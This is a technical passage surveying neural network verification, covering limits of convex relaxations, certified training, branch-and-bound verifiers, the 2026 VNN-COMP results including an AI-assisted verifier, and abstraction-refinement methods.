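u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value.

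The two neurons' weighted sums add up to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. When both neurons are on, the pair (u₁, u₂) therefore lies in the triangle with u₁ ≥ 0, u₂ ≥ 0 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. When one neuron is off, the other can exceed 1. The input (−1, −1) gives (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). The set of reachable pairs is the triangle with a spike along each axis out to 2, and it is not convex.

The true minimum of the output is 1. Inside the triangle neither u₁ nor u₂ exceeds 1, so the output equals 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On the spike where u₂ = 0 and u₁ runs from 1 to 2, the output is (u₁ − 1) + 1 = u₁, which is also at least 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the other spike.

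Any convex relaxation that proceeds layer by layer must include both (2, 0) and (0, 2) in its set of values for (u₁, u₂), so it must also include their midpoint, (1, 1). No input produces that pair; the input halfway between the two corners, (−1, 0), gives (½, ½). Later constraints cannot remove (1, 1), because they only connect u₁ and u₂ to the layers that follow and must be sound for every pair passed to them. They must therefore allow (1, 1) with its output, |1 − 1| + |1 − 1| = 0. The lower bound is then at most 0, so no layer-by-layer convex relaxation can prove that the output is always at least 1, or even positive.

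In the earlier example with p and q, the joint relaxation was exact because the output was a weighted sum of the ReLUs, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. Here the remaining layers are not linear, and their minimum over the hull is at a point outside the reachable set.

The gap can make bounds arbitrarily loose. For every set of inputs bounded by linear inequalities and containing more than one point, and for every number T, Mao and colleagues construct a network whose best layer-by-layer lower bound is at least T below the true minimum. They do the same for upper bounds. The construction needs only one variable, t in [−1, 1]. It sets u₁ = ReLU(t + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(t), so that (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The output is 2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − ½|. It is at least T everywhere on this bent path, but it is 0 at (1, ½), the midpoint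 between the path's two ends. Scaling up a network's output also scales up its absolute error, but Mao and colleagues show that for ReLU networks the relative error can be arbitrarily large as well.

A relaxation can also treat several adjacent layers jointly. If it takes the convex hull of the whole network's input-output relation, its bounds are exact, but computing that hull is at least as hard as the original problem. If it spans only a fixed number of layers, or a fixed fraction of the depth below 100%, its bounds are inexact on some networks. To show this, Mao and colleagues insert extra layers that copy u₁ and u₂ unchanged, which a ReLU layer can do because both are non-negative. With enough copies, no group of layers treated jointly contains both the layer that creates the gap and the layers that are sensitive to it. The relaxation then passes only a convex set of (u₁, u₂) pairs from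 one part to the other, and that set contains (1, 1). For a relaxation that spans 90% of the depth, the block of copies has to be roughly nine times as deep as the original network.

The barrier also holds for networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, so Mao and colleagues suggest calling it the universal convex barrier. The proofs have been formalized in the proof checker Lean. The result concerns the worst network and doesn't show how often trained networks have gaps that matter. Salman and colleagues measured the losses of single-neuron relaxations, but the losses of the tightest joint relaxations are much harder to measure because computing them takes so long.

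### Rewriting the network or dividing the inputs

Mao and colleagues prove that either of two changes makes the bounds exact again. One is to replace the network with an equivalent one that has extra layers clipping the output to [m, M], where m and M are the smallest and largest true outputs on the inputs considered. Clipping leaves the function unchanged on those inputs but removes the false values that the relaxation added. In the example above, replacing the output f with 1 + ReLU(f − 1) raises the lower bound from 0 to the correct value of 1.

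This is circular as a verification method, because one has to know the exact range to clip to it. If the range is guessed wrongly, the clipping changes the function, and the resulting proof is about a different network. The theorem shows that an equivalent network with exact bounds exists, but it gives no practical way to find one.

Mao and colleagues present this as something that single-neuron relaxations cannot achieve, but the two results they compare have different requirements. Their theorem covers one fixed set of inputs, for which plain interval arithmetic on the clipped network also returns exactly [m, M]. The impossibility result for the maximum requires exact bounds on every box at once. Clipping max(x, y) at 1 makes the triangle bound exact on [0, 1]² but doesn't change it on [0, ½]², where the bound is ¾ instead of ½. The maximum still separates the two kinds of relaxation, because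 relaxing the neuron jointly with y bounds y + ReLU(x − y) exactly on every box.

The other remedy is to divide the inputs into parts. If every part's reachable set remains convex up to the last hidden layer's weighted sums, the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on each part, and combining the results gives exact bounds for the whole. In the example, three parts are enough:

- Where the second neuron is off, the pairs fill the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0).
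- Where the first is off and the second is on, they fill the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2).
- Where both are on, they fill the triangle.

Each of these sets is convex, and the lower bound on each part is 1. A procedure that splits until every neuron has a fixed state would need at least six parts, because it must also split the next layer's neurons. Mao and colleagues prove that, with suitable stopping rules, the tightest joint relaxation never needs more parts in the worst case than a single-neuron relaxation. They also give an example where it needs exponentially fewer parts than DeepPoly. But each part takes much more computation with the joint relaxation, so the proof may not be faster.

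### How well intervals can do on a well-chosen network

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed function. But a developer who only needs a good classifier can accept any function close enough to the desired one, and this freedom helps a great deal, even with the crudest bounds.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proved that for every continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box lie within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. The classical universal approximation theorem is the special case in which every box is a single point. It guarantees a network close to f, but not that a fast method can prove much about that network.

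Baader, Mirman and Vechev give two networks that exactly compute the same simple function, which is 1 for negative x, 0 for x above 1, and falls linearly in between. On inputs from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic gives the range [0, 3/2] for one network and the exact range [0, 1] for the other. The function can also be written as ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), for which interval arithmetic is exact. Because x occurs only once in this formula, no precision is lost by treating repeated occurrences of x as independent.

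To approximate a general function f, they cut its graph into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and build a small network for each slice. Each network outputs 1 where f is well above its slice and 0 where f is well below it, and its interval bounds always stay within [0, 1]. On any box, the bounds are exactly 1 for slices well below the range of f on that box and exactly 0 for slices well above it, so these slices add no error. The wide intervals come from slices within the range, where f itself varies, and from at most two slices near each end, which together add no more than δ at that end.

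So if a trained network is accurate and robust, another network exists that is about as accurate and whose robustness a single interval pass can prove. But the theorem does not limit the size of that network. The construction builds each slice from bumps on a grid over the input space, and the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, even splitting each pixel's range in two would give 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, about 10²³⁶.

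*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations. It also shows that no efficient construction exists in general, under the standard assumption that NP and coNP differ. If there were a fast way to convert any network into an equivalent one with tight interval bounds, one could quickly estimate the original's output range by converting it and running a single interval pass. But under the same assumption, estimating this range is strictly harder than the NP-complete problems, for outputs in [0, 1] and any tolerance below ½. (At ½ the task is trivial, because ½ is always close enough.) So making an existing robust network easy to verify can be as hard as verifying it.

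### What intervals cannot do on any network

Some limits also remain whichever network is chosen. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider classifying just three points on a line, with negative labels at −2 and 2 and a positive label at 0. Because the points are 2 apart, a perfect classifier, such as 1 − |x|, is robust around each of them at every radius below 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network allows interval arithmetic to establish this robustness for all three points at every such radius.

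A continuous network whose output is negative just left of −1 and positive just right of it must output 0 at −1. The label also changes at 1, so the output is 0 there too. The main theorem states that whenever a network takes the same value at two inputs, the interval bounds on some interval strictly between them include that value. Some interval strictly between −1 and 1 therefore has bounds that include 0. A symmetric interval around 0 with radius below 1 can cover this interval, and its bounds contain the smaller interval's bounds. They therefore also include 0, and the proof of robustness fails at that radius.

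In the running example, the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes 1 − |x|. Its true range on [−r, r] is [1 − r, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [1 − 2r, 1], which proves the positive label only for r below ½. By the approximation theorem, another network has interval bounds within 0.01 of the true range of 1 − |x|, so the proof succeeds for every r below 0.99. No single network allows the proof to succeed for every r below 1.

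Mirman and colleagues use their theorem to explain the poor accuracy of provably robust networks. This seems too strong, because the theorem rules out only the last small fraction of the radius, which practical specifications rarely need. The size of the required network and the difficulty of finding it by training look like better explanations.

Their other theorem leaves a larger gap, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer. Take points spaced 2 apart on a line with alternating labels. For any radius α up to 1, interval arithmetic cannot prove any such network robust at radius α around every point if there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. At radius ½, 9 points are already too many, and at radius 0.1, 25 are. If no interval proof is required, one hidden layer is enough for any number of points. The interval proof fails because each change of direction needs neurons that switch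 on there and then stay on. Further along the line, their slopes cancel in the true function, but interval arithmetic adds up the absolute values. After enough changes of direction, the interval at one end of the row is too wide to determine the sign. Deeper networks can avoid this by clipping intermediate values, as the slices above do.

Tighter relaxations have fewer such restrictions, at least for functions of one variable. Baader and colleagues (2023) asked which piecewise linear functions can be computed by some network whose bounds are exact on every interval. For interval arithmetic, such a network exists for every function that only rises or only falls. For DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation, one also exists for every convex function, including |x|. For joint relaxations, a network with a single hidden layer is enough for every continuous piecewise linear function. With two or more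 variables, the single-neuron methods fail again, for example on the maximum.

### Training networks to be provable

Certified training uses gradient descent to search for networks whose robustness can be proved. For each training image, it computes a lower bound on the margin over all allowed changes to the image, then adjusts the weights to raise that bound. Ordinary training raises the margin only at the image itself.

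Networks trained with interval bounds have usually reached higher provable robustness than networks trained with tighter relaxations, and Baader and colleagues (2023) note that all the leading methods at the time were based on intervals. Part of the explanation is that a training method only needs bounds that are tight on the network it ends with. Interval bounds are loose when positive and negative weights cancel, so training against them pushes the network towards weights that don't cancel, for which intervals lose little precision. Salman and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that certified training might avoid their barrier in this way.

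Tighter relaxations are also harder to optimize. Jovanović and colleagues, whose 2022 study Baader and colleagues summarize, found that for effective training, a bound should change continuously with the weights and not be too sensitive to them. Among the relaxations they compared, only intervals had both properties. DeepPoly's choice of slope, for example, can make its bound discontinuous. For a ReLU whose input ranges over [−1, u], the area rule gives the lower bound y ≥ 0 when u is at most 1, and y ≥ x when u exceeds 1. A tiny change in the weights can thus move the lower bound from 0 to −1, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. The interval lower bound is 0 in both cases.

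Tighter relaxations might still produce better networks if the optimization problem were solved. Intervals restrict the weights severely, which reduces accuracy. Tighter relaxations also give exact bounds for more of the networks that compute a given function. For a convex function of one variable, each bend can come from a ReLU that opens to the left or to the right. The triangle relaxation gives exact bounds for every combination of these choices, and the number of combinations doubles with each bend. DeepPoly with its lower slope fixed at 0 gives exact bounds for only one network of the simplest form. Mao and colleagues suggest training with joint relaxations, which they say no one has yet tried in certified training.

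Current results give an idea of how much certified training lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues also report accuracies for the six provably robust classifiers on which α,β-CROWN sometimes ran out of time. All six were trained with MTL-IBP, which combines the loss on adversarial examples with the loss computed from interval bounds. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and α,β-CROWN proved robust within 1,000 seconds. A radius of 8/255 allows each colour value to change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, which is barely visible.

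| Data set and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

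Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers were already more than 95% accurate in 2019. The normal network trained for radius 2/255 makes more than three times as many errors on unmodified images as those classifiers, and the one trained for 8/255 makes more than eight times as many. Progress at the larger radius has also been slow. The best result Baader, Mirman and Vechev could cite, from 2018, had 49.49% standard accuracy and 32.04% certified accuracy.

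The last column helps show whether the verifier or the network limits certified accuracy. At radius 8/255, the normal network classifies 57.19% of the images correctly, and the verifier proved 35.49% robust and left 1.34% undecided. It must have found violations for the remaining 20% or so. A perfect verifier could therefore raise certified accuracy by at most 1.34 percentage points, and any larger gain would need a more robust network. The verifier matters more at radius 2/255. The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the normal one there, but if all undecided cases were robust, it would reach 74.6% against the normal network's 72.6%. The wide network could well be more robust but harder to verify.

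Some of the accuracy is probably lost to robustness itself, whether or not anyone proves it, but making robustness provable seems to add to the loss. In 2019, the best networks trained against attacks already withstood the known attacks on more than 50% of CIFAR-10 test images, according to Baader, Mirman and Vechev. MTL-IBP networks provably withstand attacks at 8/255 on only 35%. The comparison is imperfect, since a stronger attack might defeat the attack-trained networks on more images.

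None of the theorems above shows that this loss is unavoidable. Accurate networks with tight interval bounds exist wherever accurate and robust functions do, but they may be enormous, and no known training method finds them. For now, anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the less accurate network, because the proof doesn't cover the more accurate one. That may be acceptable for a small controller with a narrow task, but it is much less so for a system people use for its capabilities.

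## Splitting the problem until the bounds decide it

Bounds computed over the whole input set are often too loose to prove anything about a network that was not trained for verification. A verifier can recover precision by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately, because a relaxation is usually tighter on a smaller case. This method is called branch and bound, and the strongest current verifiers all use it.

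### The procedure

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard splitting procedure. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole problem. It takes a case from the list and computes a sound lower bound on the quantity that the specification requires to be positive, such as the margin. If the bound is positive, the verifier closes the case. Otherwise it splits the case in two and adds both halves to the list. Once the list is empty, the specification holds, because the closed cases cover every allowed input. Most verifiers also run the real network on inputs that seem likely to break the specification, and return "violated" as soon as one does.

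The two common ways to split a case are cutting the range of an input and treating an unstable neuron's "on" and "off" states separately.

Suppose we want to prove that the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), never exceeds 1.2 on [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic on the whole range gives an upper bound of 2, which is too loose to prove this. Splitting the range at x = 0 makes the interval bounds exact, because one neuron is off in each half. The upper bound is then 1 on both halves, which proves the claim.

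The number of cases in the proof depends on where the verifier splits the input. If it cuts at 0.5 instead, the bound is low enough on the right part, but on [−1, 0.5] the upper bound is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which is too high. Cutting that part again at its midpoint, −0.25, gives upper bounds of 1 and 0.75, so the proof needs three cases instead of two. Splitting on the first neuron avoids the extra case because the neuron switches exactly at zero.

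A single split also removes the error for the maximum of two numbers, a function that no ReLU network can compute with exact triangle bounds on every box. The network y + ReLU(x − y) outputs x when the neuron is on and y when it is off. On the unit square both are at most 1, so the split gives an upper bound of 1, which is the true maximum.

### When the search is sure to finish

Splitting on neurons gives a complete verifier because a network has finitely many neurons. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, the network is a single linear function in that case, and a linear program finds its exact minimum. If the minimum is positive, the property holds in that case. Otherwise, the input that attains the minimum is a real counterexample.

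Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so n of them can lead to 2ⁿ cases. The search usually stops far earlier because the bounds decide many cases after a few splits, and fixing one neuron often settles others, as in the running example. When Ren and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on five small image classifiers, the search trees had between 163 and 2,535 cases, depending on the network.

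Splitting on inputs gives a weaker guarantee. Bounds tighten as the boxes shrink, so the proof eventually succeeds if the required quantity stays at least some fixed distance above zero. If the quantity can reach zero without going below it, the search may never end. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but on an interval from c to c + w with c ≥ 0, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of w. This bound stays positive however small the intervals become, so it never proves that the expression is at most 0. The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network gives 32 boxes, which is manageable, but doing the same for every pixel of an image gives far too many. Verifiers therefore tend to split inputs for small controllers and neurons for image classifiers.

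Other complete verifiers face the same doubling. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) point out in *SART* that logical solvers, mixed-integer programs and branch and bound all make one on/off choice per unstable neuron, and they show that some of these choices are unnecessary. Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer has a positive weight in the quantity to be minimized. Minimizing that quantity makes the neuron's output y as small as the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z allow, where z is the neuron's weighted sum. The smallest such y is exactly ReLU(z), so the relaxation is exact at this neuron, and only neurons in this layer with negative weights need a split. For an upper bound the signs are reversed, so over both bounds half of the last layer's choices are unnecessary.

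The argument does not apply to earlier layers, and Xu and colleagues prove that the choices there are unavoidable unless P = NP. Their verifier, LayerABS, partly avoids them by treating each layer in turn as the last one. This tightens the bounds on that layer's neurons, which leaves fewer unstable neurons in later layers. LayerABS reduced verification time by up to 66.7% compared with β-CROWN, the splitting method in α,β-CROWN.

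### Cheap bounds inside a case

Fixing a neuron's state helps most if the verifier also uses what that state implies about the inputs. A condition such as "this weighted sum is at least zero" generally cuts the input box at a slant. A linear program can handle the slanted region exactly, but solving one for each of thousands of cases is slow. Ladner and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN instead builds the condition into its linear bounds, which a GPU can compute for many cases at once.

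In the running example, suppose we are in the case where the first neuron is on, so x ≥ 0, but the verifier still minimizes over all of [−1, 1]. The first neuron outputs exactly x. If the second has a lower bound of 0, the lower bound on the sum is x, which reaches its minimum of −1 at x = −1, outside the case. For any β ≥ 0, βx is never negative within the case, so x − βx is still a valid lower bound there. With β = 1 this bound is 0 everywhere, so minimizing it over the whole interval gives the exact answer, 0.

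In a real network, each split neuron has its own β. The verifier adjusts the β values by gradient steps, together with the slopes of the ReLU lower bounds (the α in its name). Any non-negative β gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time. Once all neurons have fixed states, the best values give the same minimum as the linear program.

α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that remove false behaviours from the relaxation. Let q₁ and q₂ be 1 when the neurons of the running example are on and 0 when they are off. Their outputs then satisfy y₁ ≤ q₁ and y₂ ≤ q₂, but a relaxation lets both q's be 1 at once. In the real network x and −x cannot both be positive, so we may add q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1. (At x = 0 both outputs are zero, and we can count the neurons as off.) It follows that y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, which is the exact upper bound, and no split was needed.

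Finding useful cuts is harder in a large network, but the verifier can derive some from cases it has already closed. If it has closed the case in which neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 5 is off, no counterexample can have that combination, so it can add q₁ + q₂ − q₅ ≤ 1 to every case still open. A related technique, Clip-and-Verify, discards parts of a case that are already proved and tightens the bounds on inner neurons. It reduced problem size and running time by more than half on networks used to prove that a controller is stable, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

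### Using a failed proof to choose the next split

Verifiers commonly choose which neuron to split by the width of its range or by an estimate of how much splitting it would improve the bound. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, base the choice on the failed proof. If the linear lower bound on the margin is negative somewhere in the box, the verifier finds the bound's lowest point by setting each input to the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end if it is negative. It then runs the real network on this input. If the network violates the specification, the verifier has found a real counterexample and stops. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious, and the relaxation must be too loose at that point.

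Li and colleagues give an example with two neurons that have equal weight in the output. The first has a weighted sum in [−2, 18] and the second in [−4, 4]. At the spurious counterexample, the sums are 8 and 0. The first neuron's upper line gives 0.9 × 8 + 1.8 = 9, which is 1 above the true value. The second neuron's upper line gives 2, which is 2 above the true value of 0. Splitting the second neuron therefore removes twice as much error at that point, although a rule based on width would split the first.

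The method multiplies this gap by the neuron's influence on the bound and splits the neuron with the highest score. It counts only errors in the upper line, because the verifier can already reduce errors in the lower line by adjusting that line's slope. The table compares the method with BaBSR, which estimates the improvement from a split, and FSB, which tries candidate splits before choosing one. Each entry gives the average number of splits and average time.

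| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

A few hard problems dominate these averages, since the median number of splits never exceeded 52. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the new method was at least as fast as BaBSR on 82% to 98% of problems, but it did worse on average on the wide network, where a few problems needed very large searches. FSB needed the fewest splits throughout and was the fastest on average on three of the four networks, so trying out splits seems worth the extra computation on hard problems.

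Ren and colleagues instead save time by not bounding every case on the way down the tree. The bound usually rises with each split, so their verifier fixes several neurons at once, then searches back up for the first case it can prove. This reduced average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems.

### The 2026 competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives the broadest comparison of verifiers. In 2026 the organizers ran 13 tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 questions, grouped into 24 benchmarks of related questions. On each benchmark the best tool scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so the highest possible total is 2,400. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that came ninth.

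| Tool | Score | Specifications proved | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN answered 94% of the questions. SuperSimple looks for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds once, without splitting. It found most of the violations but only about a quarter as many proofs as the winner. This overstates the value of splitting somewhat, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and some benchmarks leave out questions that plain CROWN can prove. ACAS Xu is a fairer test. SuperSimple proved 54 specifications there, while each of the top three tools proved all 139 that hold and found violations of the other 47.

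A tool can score 100 on a benchmark without solving all of it. On a set of traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights, α,β-CROWN scored 100 by finding violations of 36 of the 45 specifications, and no tool proved that any specification held. Most of the points α,β-CROWN missed overall were on two small vision transformers, where it proved 123 of 200 specifications. Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 held. The designers of this benchmark had removed most specifications with known violations, and warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

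The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The perturbations range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, but the benchmark's description doesn't specify how far each value may change. This matters because a small enough change leaves nearly every neuron stable. The proofs show that the tools can handle a network of this size, but not that VGG-16 is robust to changes anyone would notice. Each proof also covers only perturbations of one image.

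Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Some networks in the competition had up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools answered all 32 questions about them. The vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters. Two CIFAR-100 classifiers had at most 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs, and α,β-CROWN left 40 of 200 questions about them undecided. The number of inputs, the kinds of operations and the number of unstable neurons seem to matter more than size. One benchmark, Relusplitter, makes questions harder by rewriting a network as an equivalent one with more unstable neurons.

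### A verifier written largely by AI

Vibecheck came second at its first appearance, ahead of every tool from the 2025 competition except α,β-CROWN. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines zonotopes, optimized ReLU slopes, integer programming and a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver.

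This shows that AI under expert direction can quickly turn published methods into a verifier close to the best available. Bak is an experienced developer of such tools and helps organize the competition, but nnenum, an older verifier that both developers also worked on at the same university, came eleventh. The competition is weaker evidence that AI can invent new verification methods, because most of Vibecheck's components are already known and its developers call the branch-and-bound solver only "maybe new".

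The organizers recorded no incorrect answers from Vibecheck, whose code an AI wrote, and it was right on all 100 of the encoded 3SAT formulas, whose answers are known in advance. But a wrong "holds" is detected only if the answer is known or another tool finds a violation, so a clean record does not prove that the code is sound. The same is true of verifiers written by people. Who wrote the code would matter much less if each "holds" came with a proof that a small, separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues name requiring such proofs as a long-term goal.

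### Questions that run out of time

Complete verification still often fails to finish, even on networks trained to be provable. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions, or 5%. At 1,000 seconds each, those timeouts took about 35 days of computing time. Longer limits may not help much, because in the worst case doubling the time allows for only one more unstable neuron.

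The competition included 60 questions, ten for each of the same six classifiers, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. For each network, α,β-CROWN had solved two of the questions within 10 seconds, two in 10 to 100 seconds and three in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and had timed out on the other three. With an average limit of six minutes per question, α,β-CROWN answered 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

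## Proving a property on a smaller network

A verifier that runs out of time on one network may succeed on a smaller one. A property proved for a distilled copy may not hold for the original, but some rules for merging neurons produce a smaller network for which any proof of the property also applies to the original.

### Splitting neurons by their effect on the output

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, first rewrite the specification as an upper bound c on a single output. For an image of a 7, for example, a few extra neurons can compute ReLU(other score − score of 7) for each of the nine other digits and add the results. The sum is at most 0 exactly when no other digit scores higher than the digit 7. A small network g can then replace the original f if g(x) ≥ f(x) for every allowed input x, because g(x) ≤ c implies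 f(x) ≤ c.

To merge neurons without lowering the output, we need to know how each neuron affects it. A neuron is increasing if raising its value never lowers the output, and decreasing if raising its value never raises the output. Many neurons are neither, because they raise the output through some connections and lower it through others. Elboher and colleagues therefore work backwards from the output and split each hidden neuron into copies. The copies keep the original neuron's incoming weights, so they compute the same value, but each takes only some of its outgoing connections.

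Each copy of a neuron keeps only the outgoing connections whose weights have the same sign and which lead to the same type of neuron, increasing or decreasing. A copy is increasing if its weights are positive and lead to increasing neurons, or if they are negative and lead to decreasing neurons. Otherwise, it is decreasing. The new network computes the same function as the original but can have up to four times as many hidden neurons.

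### Merging two neurons

Two neurons can merge if they are in the same layer and the same class. When two increasing neurons merge, the merged neuron takes the maximum of their incoming weights on each connection and the sum of their outgoing weights, whether those outgoing weights are all positive or all negative. It also takes the maximum of their biases, because a bias counts as a weight on a constant input of 1. Decreasing neurons follow the same rule, but with the minimum instead of the maximum.

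This merge never lowers the output. Suppose the two neurons have values v₁ and v₂ and receive values uₚ from the previous layer with weights aₚ and bₚ. If no uₚ is negative, then max(aₚ, bₚ)uₚ is at least as large as both aₚuₚ and bₚuₚ, so the merged neuron's value v is at least as large as v₁ and v₂. A neuron in the next layer used to receive w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ and now receives (w₁ + w₂)v, as if both original neurons had risen to v. Both neurons are increasing, so the output cannot fall. The same argument applies to each further merge, until every hidden layer has at most four neurons.

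In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], both neurons are increasing and have positive outgoing weights. The incoming weights are 1 and −1, so the rule gives 2·ReLU(x). At x = −1 this is 0, but the true output is 1, so the merged network is unsound. The proof fails because x can be negative, and multiplying a negative x by the larger weight gives the smaller result.

ReLU outputs are never negative, so the problem can only arise in the first hidden layer, which receives the network's inputs. Elboher and colleagues state their lemma for all inputs, but the explanation of their example relies on the inputs being nonnegative. Shifting the inputs so that they are never negative solves the problem. With z = x + 1, which lies in [0, 2], the running example becomes ReLU(z − 1) + ReLU(1 − z). The largest weight and the largest bias are both 1, so merging gives 2·ReLU(z + 1).

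This network is a sound abstraction, but its output reaches 6 at z = 2, so it shows only that the original network's output is at most 6. Plain interval arithmetic gives a bound of 2, and the true maximum is 1. The abstraction's bound is loose because the merged neuron combines the first neuron's weight with the second neuron's bias, and no neuron in the original has both. A larger shift loosens the bound further, and shifting by 2 instead of 1 would raise it to 10.

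### Undoing merges when the proof fails

If the small network satisfies the specification, so does the original. Otherwise, the verifier returns a counterexample, and we run the original on it. If the original satisfies the specification on that input, the counterexample is spurious, so we undo one or more merges and try again. This is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a well-known method for verifying other kinds of systems. It always finishes if the underlying verifier does, because there are only finitely many merges to undo.

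The spurious counterexample helps to choose which merge to undo. In an example from Elboher and colleagues, three neurons have weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3) on two inputs, and merging them gives a neuron with weights (4, −1). At the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the original neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged one has value 4. For each original neuron, the method multiplies its difference in value from the merged neuron by its difference in weight on each input, and takes the larger product. The results are 9, 0 and 4, so the method separates the first neuron from the other two.

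Suppose we want to prove that the running example's output never exceeds 1.2. The merged network violates this bound at z = 2, but the original outputs 1 there, so the counterexample is spurious. Undoing the only merge brings back the original network, so the merge was wasted effort.

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu with the verifier Marabou and a limit of 20 hours per question. On 90 questions about two safety properties, merging raised the number solved from 35 to 58. For questions solved both with and without merging, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The final networks had 385 neurons on average, more than the original 310 (including inputs and outputs). Splitting had first increased the number of hidden neurons from 300 to as many as 1,200, and the merges that remained at the end removed fewer neurons than splitting had added. The final networks were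 presumably easier to verify because many of the original neurons were still merged.

Marabou alone solved 893 of 900 robustness questions, but only 805 with merging. Where both succeeded, merging reduced the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds, and the final networks averaged 104 neurons. Merging therefore saves a lot of time when a very small network is enough for the proof, but repeated refinement can take longer than verifying the original network directly.

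### Freezing neurons and reusing earlier work

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) reduces the initial growth by splitting each neuron into only two copies, one increasing and one decreasing. Two are enough because the choice between maximum and minimum depends only on whether a neuron is increasing or decreasing. The paper also adds another way to remove a neuron, called freezing, which replaces an increasing neuron with its upper bound, or a decreasing neuron with its lower bound, and adds the resulting constant to the next layer's biases.

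Freezing the second neuron of the running example at its upper bound of 1 leaves ReLU(x) + 1, which is at most 2. This bound is much tighter than the 6 from merging, and freezing doesn't require shifting the inputs. Freezing both neurons leaves the constant 2, which is the interval bound. The method estimates how much accuracy each merge or freeze would lose and picks the one that would lose the least.

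Liu and colleagues also found that the order of merges affects the resulting network. Suppose one neuron connects to two neurons in the next layer with weights 1 and 3, and a second neuron connects to the same two with weights 3 and 1. If we merge the earlier pair first, the summed weights are 4 and 4, and merging the later pair takes their maximum, 4. If we merge the later pair first, the maxima are 3 and 3, and merging the earlier pair adds them to get 6. Both results are sound, but undoing merges in an arbitrary order can produce an unsound network. Liu and colleagues therefore record which merges depend on which, and undo a merge only when no remaining merge depends on it.

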